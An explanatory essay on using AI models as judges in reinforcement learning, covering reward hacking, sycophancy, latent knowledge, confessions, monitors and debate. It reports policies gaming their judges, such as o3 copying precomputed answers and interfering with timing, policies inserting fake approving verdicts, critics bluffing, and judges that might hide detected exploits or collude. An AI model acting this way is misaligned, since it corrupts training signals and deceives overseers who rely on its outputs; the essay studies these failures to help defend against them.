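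They noticed the problem by reading the jokes, and their only measures of quality were their own taste and their readers'. One reader asked Claude about a joke and got a score of 6. When the reader explained that some of the jokes would be bad and asked for complete honesty, Claude gave it 3 and criticized it accurately. Another reader used a similar prompt, and Claude called the joke disjointed but still gave it 7. A second judge may therefore disagree with the first, but the size of the disagreement can depend on the prompt.

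Wahi reports a case in which the judge noticed a relevant feature but misjudged its value. A software library silently discarded every error and had live passwords written into its code, yet the judge gave it 4 out of 5 and praised its error handling as defensive. More information or closer attention would not obviously have helped, because the judge had already noticed how the library handled errors. A value judge could likewise read that one child gave up work to nurse the parent and treat this as a reason to leave that child less.

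### Cases that involve human ratings

Much of the evidence about flattery comes from human ratings, and we can infer little from it about how AI judges behave. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that a reward model trained on people's preferences can learn to score responses higher when they mirror the user's views. The paper cites evidence that sycophancy increases during training on human feedback, as the policy learns to exploit this bias. A value judge trained on such ratings could acquire the same bias.

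Human and AI feedback can also fail in different ways. Earlier assistants that Bai and colleagues had trained on human ratings often gave stock replies such as "I can't answer that" to sensitive questions. The researchers suspect this happened because they had asked raters only which reply was more harmless. The policy trained on AI feedback was almost never evasive, but it became preachy when overtrained.

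OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case that is hard to classify. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175%. OpenAI later traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward scored outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other outputs for the same task. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of other responses.

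The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI suspects that outputs mentioning goblins ended up in later training data and made the model even more likely to mention them. OpenAI does not say whether a language model, a trained reward model or something else supplied the reward, so this may not be a case of AI feedback. The case still shows how long a small preference in a reward can go unnoticed. Users complained of odd habits in November, but OpenAI found the cause only after it released GPT-5.4 the following year, when GPT-5.5 was already in training.

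### How common gaming is

These reports can't be used to estimate how often policies exploit their judges, because developers rarely write about runs in which nothing went wrong and cannot report exploitation that they, like the judge, failed to detect. Sudden or comical failures are also easier to notice than a slow drift towards longer and more confident answers.

Unusually, Su also reports the runs that went well. Of the 16 runs, 12 used GPT-4o's verdicts on HotpotQA as at least part of the reward, and one of those 12 failed. It was one of four runs in which those verdicts were the whole reward, and the other three models behaved normally.

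Su later replaced the judge's long prompt with a five-line one and saw no reward hacking in many further runs. The shorter prompt may have helped, but this could also be luck. If one run in twelve fails whatever the prompt, there is about an 18% chance that 20 runs in a row will all go well.

### Whether a stronger judge would have helped

Most developers used one judge and can only guess what a better one would have done. Gandhi and colleagues tested their policies' tricks on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to train against, and every trick worked less well than on the small judge used in training. Before training, the small judge's scores had correlated with Claude's at above 0.5 on both criteria, which was one reason for choosing it. That agreement did not last once the policies began optimizing for the small judge's scores. A policy trained against Claude might have found different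 tricks, or none.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained the same policy against a weaker and a stronger judge. At intervals, it measured what share of the criteria the judge had newly begun to credit were rejected by all three reference models. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The weaker judge made about seven times as many such mistakes overall, but both judges made the same kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions. They accepted half of a two-part requirement, credited points the answer never stated, or accepted content that was only roughly on the right topic.

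The stronger judge also roughly halved the decline in overall quality, as rated by the reference models without the criteria. It could not eliminate the decline, because the criteria were partly responsible for it.

The same study also trained policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters against GPT-4o-mini on medical questions. The share of wrongly credited criteria started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, as it had with the 7-billion-parameter policy. This agrees with evidence from Wang and from Gao and colleagues that the judge's quality matters more than its advantage in capability over the policy. However, each combination of judge and policy had only one training run, and a failure as irregular as the one Su saw could easily not appear in a single run.

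## Whether a judge that could detect an exploit reports it

A judge can overrate an answer even when it is able to detect the answer's flaws. The judge in *OPD Before RL* detected missing content once it was instructed to ignore bare claims of correctness and to quote the text that met each criterion. Under the original instructions, it had given all eight answers to a question full marks 41.2% of the time, which left no difference in score to train on.

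### Three things that have to happen

An exploit lowers the score only if the judge can detect it, does detect it while scoring, and lets what it detected affect the score. If a, b and c are the probabilities of these three events, each given the ones before it, the exploit lowers the score with probability

a × b × c.

Suppose a judge could detect 90% of invented inheritance rules if asked to check for them. While scoring, it notices 60% of those, and it marks the draft down in 80% of the cases it notices, so it penalizes only 43% of invented rules. A much more capable judge that could detect 99% of them would still penalize less than 48% if the other two rates stayed the same. If better instructions instead raised the original judge's rate of noticing while scoring from 60% to 95%, it would penalize 68%. Arguments that a judge as capable as the optimizing system resists exploitation are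 mostly about what the judge could detect if asked.

All three failures produce the same undeserved high score, so researchers need other data to tell them apart.

| Failure | When someone asks directly about the exploit | Reasoning or internal activity during scoring |
|---|---|---|
| The judge cannot detect the exploit | Misses it | No sign of it |
| The judge could detect it but does not while scoring | Catches it | No sign of it |
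| The judge detects it but gives a high score anyway | Usually catches it | Signs of it |

Zhou's judge seems to belong in the middle row, because it accepted most wrong answers until it had to commit to its own answer first. Judges in the last row are the hardest to identify. A judge that concealed an exploit it had detected might also deny it when asked, and then only its internal activity would distinguish it from a judge that could not detect the exploit.

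### What a judge's activations contain

Researchers can look for knowledge that a judge doesn't report by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts human ratings from the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally). Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tried this on 50 open models in *Opening LLM Judges*. They used a test whose designers had made the worse of two answers look better. The judges' verdicts matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time, although the median judge was right 89% of the time on an easier version. A probe on the same judges' activations was right 84.6% of the time.

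Much of that gain may come from superficial cues. Always choosing the shorter answer would have been right 79.9% of the time on this test, and a probe can learn such a rule. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe was right 68.6% of the time. That is still well above the accuracy of the verdicts, and above the 50.7% that a probe reached with shuffled labels.

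A successful probe shows that information is present, but the judge may never have used it. Mukherjee and Sitaram also edited the judges' activations and found that changes in the middle layers could reverse the verdict. They do not claim that the judges relied on the signal the probe reads. The result makes it less likely that these judges were unable to tell the answers apart, but it does not show whether they detected the better answer and still chose the other one.

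The gap also depends on the task. It almost disappeared on tests where length predicted the right answer poorly. The probe had no advantage on two tasks where judges scored one answer at a time against written criteria, which are closer to what a value judge does if it scores one draft at a time.

Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, did find a gap between what judges encode and the scores they give when rating single texts. They had two models with 27 billion parameters rate news summaries, then trained probes on experts' ratings of 1,280 summaries and tested them on 320 others. They measured agreement with the experts on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). For coherence, the judges' own scores reached 0.50 and 0.59, while the probes reached 0.68 for both. For consistency, which asks whether a summary contradicts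 its source, the probe agreed with the experts more than the judge's own scores did for one model (0.69 versus 0.53) but less for the other (0.56 versus 0.64).

The gap between the judges and the probes was largest in fluency, where the judges' scores disagreed with the experts more than chance would predict (−0.42 and −0.11) and the probes reached 0.56 and 0.60. But the judges' instructions specified text without formatting problems, and every summary was in lowercase. The judges may have reported what their instructions specified, while the probes learned from the ratings that the experts did not mind lowercase. A value judge could likewise differ from people because it understood "approve on reflection" differently, even if it reported everything it detected.

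### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

If a judge knows more than it reports, the obvious remedy is to train it to report what it knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain in *Eliciting latent knowledge* why this is difficult. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. Some sequences let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video looks fine. To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense represent the tampering.

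The developers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that such training could produce:

- A direct translator takes what the AI has worked out about the vault and puts it into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

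Both reporters answer every training question correctly, because people can see what is really happening in those cases. They differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, and then the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues consider it unclear which reporter this training strategy would find, but they look for any plausible case in which a strategy fails.

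Mistakes in the training data determine which kind of judge training favors. Suppose people rate 10,000 drafts about inheritance and approve 200 that contain an invented rule they failed to spot. A judge that reports what people would think if they knew the rule was invented is marked wrong on those 200. Training therefore favors a judge that predicts what these raters would say, because it matches all 10,000 ratings.

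This is especially awkward for a value judge, which is meant to predict what people would approve of if they were better informed, because its training ratings come from people who aren't. A judge can fit those ratings perfectly by predicting ordinary approval, and a policy trained against it would learn to exploit whatever those raters fail to notice. Making the judge more capable might even make it better at simulating those raters. A general language model prompted to act as the judge has not been fitted to one set of ratings in this way, but its developers have usually trained it on some kind of human feedback.

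### Models that cheat and say so

A model can know what people want and still not act on it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests in which OpenAI's o3 model had to write fast programs. In one case, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, returned it as its own, and interfered with the timing. When METR, an organization that tests AI models, then asked o3 whether this plan fitted the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its exploits did fit the user's intention, so its understanding was incomplete.

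METR also added instructions against cheating to one task, ran each version 20 times, and found almost no effect. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists a cheating rate of 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for methods the designer had probably intended, a difference of three runs that could easily be chance. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts, though METR thought the model could probably tell that the scenario was contrived.

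In these tests, o3 performed tasks rather than judging them, so the evidence bears on judges only indirectly. It is partly encouraging, because o3 judged its own plan correctly as soon as METR asked about it. But METR suspects that o3 cheated because its training had rewarded high scores. If developers reward a judge for matching ratings, its understanding of what they want may have just as little influence on the scores it gives.

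### Asking the judge to look for exploits

A judge that correctly identifies exploits when asked might catch more of them if developers always asked. METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read transcripts and flag cheating. On one set of runs, it caught four of the five known cases, including two that a search for suspiciously high scores had missed. It also raised many false alarms, so people had to review what it flagged.

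In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested such judges more thoroughly. They built three tasks with flawed rewards for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. In programming, the policy could replace the tests that graded its work. In medical chat, it could earn half marks by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In short biographies, the reward gave too much weight to the number of facts, whether or not they were true. The judges' prompt described the scoring and explained reward hacking in general terms, but did not reveal the particular flaw. It also told the judges to look at what a response did rather than what it claimed to do.

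The table shows how well these judges detected exploits before any policy trained against them.

| Task | Judge | AUC | Exploits flagged | Other responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Kimi K2.5 | 0.909 | 87.1% | 4.7% |
| Programming | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.884 | 84.2% | 11.1% |
| Programming | GLM 5.1 | 0.838 | 67.0% | 4.2% |
| Programming | Qwen3 235B | 0.820 | 67.3% | 3.5% |
| Medical chat | Qwen3 235B | 0.694 | 14.1% | 3.2% |
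| Biographies | Qwen3 235B | 0.658 | 29.4% | 25.4% |

The same judge that flagged two-thirds of the programming exploits missed most of the flattery and invented facts, which are closer to what a value judge must catch. Letting it reason first did not help on either task. The judge could see in the program that a test had been replaced, but it had no doctor's answer or encyclopedia to check the flattery and invented facts against, and rewording its instructions would not have supplied that information. Christiano's informed oversight problem probably explains part of the difference.

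Wong and colleagues then trained policies with a penalty for flagged responses. In programming, a working solution earned 3.5 points, the penalty was 3 points, and the policy solved about 35% of problems honestly when exploitation usually began. An honest attempt, which earned half a point just for code that ran, was therefore worth about 1.55 points before penalties, and a successful exploit 3.5. If the judge flags a share r of exploits and f of honest attempts, honesty pays better when 3.5 − 3r is less than 1.55 − 3f, or

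r − f > 0.65.

Qwen3 235B starts just below this line, at 0.64, while Kimi starts at 0.82. The line is of little use for predicting what happens later, because the policy can learn which exploits the judge misses.

Most of the ten programming runs with Qwen3 235B as the judge still ended in exploitation. In the three runs that Wong and colleagues examined with other judges, Qwen3 235B's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three judges that the policy had never trained against fell by 30% to 34%, so the policy had found weaknesses the judges shared. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy. The policy solved 19.4% of problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the judge, compared with 12.7% with Qwen3 235B, although the two judges had started with similar detection rates. Simulated judges that made random errors and were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as real judges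 of similar or higher accuracy, because a policy cannot learn to exploit random errors.

Wong and colleagues got better results when they used a more capable judge, had it flag responses more readily, and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. In medical chat, exploitation fell by 23 percentage points compared with training without a judge, to the level they saw when the reward had no flaw, and the policy's medical accuracy did not decline. In biographies, exploitation fell by 86 points. The policy largely stopped the extreme padding, but only 32% of its facts were correct, compared with 11% without the judge and 49% when the reward had no flaw.

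No judge in the study graded the same responses under both kinds of prompt, so the benefit of the wording alone is unknown. The biographies allow a rough comparison, because their reward already included a quality rating from Qwen3 235B, which was asked about accuracy. Policies that padded their biographies with invented facts received an average quality rating of 0.39, compared with 0.54 for policies trained on the sound reward, but the extra credit for detail was worth nearly eight times as much as this drop. A value judge that detects an invented rule could likewise subtract a little for it and add more for apparent expertise.

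### Rewarding honesty separately

Developers can ask the policy to disclose its exploits instead of relying on the judge to find them. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a confession after its answer. The confession states what the answer should have achieved and whether it did, and lists any doubtful decisions. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, so admitting to an exploit raises the confession's reward without changing the answer's.

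In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of all cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of the cases where it misbehaved.

One of OpenAI's experiments used a weak judge for both the policy's answers and its confessions. The task was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The policy learned to write the required number after each sentence, whether or not the sentence had that many words. The judge became worse at detecting broken constraints in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly every failure.

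Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this by comparing the rewards for honesty and lying. Let v be the probability that the judge accepts a true confession, and w the probability that it accepts a false denial. Honesty earns more whenever

v > w.

Even if the judge is easy to fool, with w at 50%, honesty is still the better strategy for the policy if a true confession convinces the judge more than half the time. A confession could plausibly be that convincing because the judge has to check only the fault that the policy points out, and confirming a flaw is easier than confirming that there is none. For example, a policy that looked for an inheritance rule and found none can report that.

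The inequality can also reverse. Suppose a draft subtly favors one child, and the judge would accept a denial 98% of the time because it finds nothing wrong. If it understands and accepts a true confession only 90% of the time, the policy gets more reward by denying the bias. Confessing to something trivial might be even safer. The method is therefore most promising for blatant exploits that the policy can easily demonstrate.

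OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from confusion, such as when the model failed to detect its own mistake. A policy that treats a false rule as true likewise detects no mistake to confess. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer developers' questions honestly but never mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

Developers also cannot use a confession to lower the reward for the answer, since the policy would then have a reason to hide its exploits, but they can use it to find and repair the judge's flaws. METR prefers such repairs to punishing each exploit that a monitor catches, because punishment may teach a policy to exploit its judge more subtly. A judge could likewise give its score in one output and report any doubts about the draft in another, which would be rewarded only for accuracy.

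### The regress objection

These methods assume that some model will report honestly, and critics can object that this is circular. Developers want a value judge because they cannot check whether a very capable policy behaves well. To trust the judge, they must know that it reports what it knows in cases they cannot check. But a training method that reliably produced such a judge could presumably produce a trustworthy policy too, which would make the judge unnecessary.

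*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) describes a similar difficulty in plans to have AI systems do alignment research. Developers would first have to align the AI researcher, which might require solving some of the hard problems they wanted it to solve. Hubinger notes that current models often do not reveal important facts about their goals and knowledge, and expects this to get worse as behavior becomes harder to evaluate. He thinks developers should train models directly to be honest about themselves.

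One reply is that a judge needs much less than full alignment. It only has to answer a limited set of questions truthfully, not want good outcomes or act well over long periods. Christiano and colleagues argue that truthful answers to quite narrow questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room, may be enough to define acceptable goals even for a very powerful AI. This reply suits a judge that checks whether a draft invents a rule. It is weaker for the value judge's main question, what people would approve of on ideal reflection, because nobody can test the answer the way they can check where a diamond is.

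Developers could also use an earlier model that people have tested for longer. A commenter on Hubinger's essay argues that each aligned model can help align its successor, which will be less capable than its predecessor for most of its training. Hubinger agrees that this is the main hope, but he expects capabilities to grow exponentially, widening the gap between successive models. If ability doubles with each generation, for example, the difference grows from 1 to 2 to 4, while the ratio stays at 2. His worry is therefore much stronger if oversight depends on the difference than if it depends on the ratio. He also warns that a misaligned model might shape its successor to share its goals.

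An older judge is less capable than the policy. That may matter little if the judge's own quality matters more than its advantage over the policy, as Wang's experiments suggest, but Wong and colleagues found that more capable judges resisted exploitation better. Developers may have to choose between an older judge they have tested thoroughly and a newer one that is harder to fool.

A third reply is that a frozen judge receives no reward for giving high scores, unlike the models in Africa and Ting's experiments, which learned to inflate their own grades. It therefore has less incentive to hide an exploit than the policy has to use one. This would not hold if the judge and the policy colluded, which is easier to imagine when both are copies of one model.

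The human simulator misleads people even when it has no motive to deceive them, because it gives the answers that its training rewarded. A developer who looked for signs of deception might find none.

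## Debate as a way to strengthen a weaker judge

A judge may not need to be as capable as the policy if it can use the policy's own ability. In debate training, a second copy of the policy acts as a critic and argues against each answer, and the judge reads both the answer and the criticism before deciding. The judge then only has to assess objections, which may take much less ability than finding them. For example, if a draft about an estate leaves out the mortgage, the critic earns a reward for pointing out the omission.

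### Why an opponent might help

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through debate. Its central claim is that in a debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Suppose an AI tells a judge how many primes there are below a million, and a second AI disputes the answer. The judge can only add and test one number at a time. The first AI must also state how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half, and the two counts must add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and the second AI says which. They then repeat the process on that half. After about 20 halvings they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test. With perfect play on both sides, a judge limited to quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems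 that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. If the same judge checks a single AI's answers without a debate, it can settle only problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly.

No certificate can show a value judge that a draft is free of serious errors, but debate can provide some evidence. If a capable opponent has looked hard for an error and found none that convinces the judge, there is more reason to think the draft has none. Irving and colleagues infer that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can achieve, though they did not know whether people are above it. If this is right, a judge would have to pass that fixed threshold instead of keeping up with the policy.

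### Debate training in mathematics

Kenton and colleagues trained one policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, both to propose solutions to competition-style mathematics problems and to criticize them. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed frozen and could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems. The policy's own accuracy started slightly below that level and soon surpassed it.

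The judge voted eight times on whether the proposer's final answer was correct. If r is the share of votes for the proposer, the proposer's reward is r and the critic's is

1 − r.

If the proposer wins six of eight votes, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so the proposer and critic cannot both gain by agreeing to fool the judge. After training, developers keep only the proposer's first answer from the debate.

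Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if the verdicts match the answer key perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated to it. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Its MCC is then 0.49. If training raises the share of wrong answers it accepts to 70%, the MCC falls to 0.11.

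Without a critic, the policy's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. Accuracy rose at first, then declined. The policy learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. About 90% of its answers included such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

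In one example, a boss adds nine letters to a pile one at a time, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 is done by lunch, and the task is to count the ways the afternoon's typing could go. The policy answered 128 instead of the correct 704, because it assumed that letter 9 always arrived after lunch and was typed first. It then wrote a page of imaginary verdicts on its own solution, including "Bob can't find flaws". The judge repeated the faulty argument and accepted it.

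With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy leveled off instead of falling. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the true answers supplied the reward. Debate therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the truth. This percentage is rough, because the 77.3% comes from a single run. If that figure were one point higher or lower, the share recovered would be 37% or 57%.

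The lasting plateau matters more than the two extra points. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to find each run's peak. Developers without a key would not know when to stop, and without a critic they could easily train past the peak. However, the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer, so slower learning alone would have delayed exploitation somewhat.

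Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimization will exploit any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", unless developers add something to prevent it. If they are right, being as capable as the policy is not enough to protect a judge in a long training run. Every policy they trained against a judge alone learned to exploit it, but each policy also became more capable than the judge early in training, so these runs do not test a judge that stays as capable as the policy.

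### An extra round for a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate can make up for a worse judge. They weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, which left it hardly able to solve the problems itself. They then compared three formats: the solution alone, the solution with a critique, and the solution with a critique and the proposer's rebuttal.

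The weakened judge was least reliable with the solution alone and most reliable with the rebuttal, and the policy's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, the policy became nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and a critique. The weakened judge's MCC started lower than the normal judge's but fell at about the same rate. A rebuttal had not helped in preliminary runs with the normal judge.

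Another round of argument can therefore make up for some of the judge's lost ability, which neither the gap hypothesis nor the judge-quality hypothesis takes into account. The arguments were often bad. The critic invented quotations from the solution and claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the proposer replied in bold and capital letters. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it saw the rebuttal.

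### The critic can exploit the judge too

The critic is also rewarded for persuading the judge, so it has an incentive to exploit the judge, just as the proposer does. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. The proposer's reward was then close to zero for right and wrong answers alike, so it learned little about mathematics and its accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing longer ones. They think critics will exploit current judges unless developers restrict them in some way like this. However, 150 words may be too few for a critic to explain a subtle error.

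The critic's instructions made no lasting difference to its behavior. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that mattered. Late in training, it rarely conceded anything and behaved just like a critic told to find the strongest case against every solution. It often pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped, but it also complained about ambiguous wording in the problems.

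In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, yet the proposer's accuracy still rose. These results are compatible because a critic that fools the judge mostly causes it to reject good answers. Rad and colleagues' model implies that the policy can still improve as long as the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. A proposer that fools the judge does more damage because it earns rewards for wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues' policy had largely mastered its problems before training and that its reasoning was limited to 768 tokens, so the two experiments are hard to compare directly.

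Kenton and colleagues also tested whether a critic could learn to help the judge. They froze the proposer and used the answer key to reward the critic. The critic learned reasonably well when its task was to say whether a solution was correct, but improved only slowly when its task was to convince the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn much from it. The policy's ability helps the judge little if the judge cannot recognize when the critic is right.

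### When a critic has something to offer

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when a critic improves a judge's verdicts, without training any models. In each of five pairings, a stronger model proposed and defended a solution, a copy of it acted as the critic and chose whether to agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged. The baseline was the same exchange without the critic.

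The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and wrong answers. The last column shows how often the judge did some checking itself when it reached a correct verdict.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from critic | Judge checked, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
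| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | Code | +7.3 to +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The range for the third pairing reflects two different prompts for the judge, and the last two differences could be chance.

Debate helped only where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In every pairing, the proposer solved more problems than the judge and was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but neither fact predicted where debate would help. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic and judge were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the critic may have had nothing to add. In those pairings the judge also tended to summarize the critic's claims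 instead of checking them, and with only five pairings Elasky and colleagues cannot separate the two explanations.

Where debate did help, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's. This suggests that debate can make a judge about as good as the critic but not much better. If the critic shares the proposer's false belief about inheritance law, neither will correct the judge. Kenton and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since their judge started about as capable as the policy and the benefit of debate appeared as training went on.

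Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. The research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-n sampling to approximate debate training on 28 coding, logic and proof problems. Adding a critic reduced exploitation of the judge on the coding and proof problems, but choosing the most damaging of ten critiques did not measurably improve accuracy. Adding a rebuttal helped on coding and logic but hurt on proofs. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that a frozen critic did no better than no critic. A proposer cannot learn a trick that works on every problem through best-of-n sampling, so this method may understate the value of a critic that learns alongside the proposer.

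### Checking the critic's claims

Developers can remove the critic's incentive to bluff if something other than the judge checks its objections. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for short biographies. A biography has to pass every factual check, so one error is enough to fail it. The critic names one fact that it expects to be wrong, and an external program compares that fact with Wikipedia, so forceful language doesn't help the critic. If the fact is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the writer gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

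In eight-sentence biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% and used 5.7 times as many checks. Training against a reward model reached only 72.3%. But the same checking program supplied both the rewards and the final scores, so any errors it made could have inflated the first two results.

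This method suits invented inheritance rules and faulty sums, which a program can look up or recalculate, but no program can confirm that a draft undervalues the years of nursing. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains critics for tasks that no program can check by having a judge assess whether each critique targets a real weakness and leads to an improvement. The critic's reward then depends on a judge again, and the critic could learn to exploit that judge.

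### Debating questions of value

Irving and colleagues' main example of a debate is about where to go on vacation. One AI recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Although the question is one of preference, the debate depends on a fact that the user can check. A debate about the estate could similarly depend on a fact about the mortgage or the law. If the debaters agree on all the facts and still disagree about how much the nursing should count, the judge has no disputed fact to check and must rely on its own view.

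Irving and colleagues doubted whether debate would persuade people to give up mistaken moral views. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had AI models debate 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, regardless of which models debated or which side each defended. Its prior opinion may have settled most debates, but some of the dilemmas also had one clearly better side. When the researchers described a judge with particular opinions, the debaters often chose to defend the side that judge would favor, even if they had earlier given the opposite view. A policy trained by debate could learn to flatter a value judge in the same way, though an opposing critic would have a reason to object.

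Debate has had more encouraging results when people hold prior beliefs about factual questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate made people more accurate at judging COVID-19 claims, even when they held strong views. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate raised people's accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics from 41.3% to 57.6%. Results for AI judges were mixed: GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The people had much more room to improve because the study was designed so that about half of them started with a false belief. Neither study used debaters trained to exploit the judges.

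Training may also work less well on questions of value because the critic can always find a real objection. A correct solution to a mathematics problem contains no error that changes the answer, so the critic can only complain about the wording, and such complaints rarely won a majority of the judge's votes. But any division of the estate leaves one of the children with a real grievance. If the critic can always win by describing that grievance vividly, the proposer may learn to avoid recommending a division.

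Kenton and colleagues plan to study debate on tasks without answer keys, and suggest using a more powerful model as the reference judge. If that model also mistook refusing to choose for wisdom, it would not expose a policy that merely refused.
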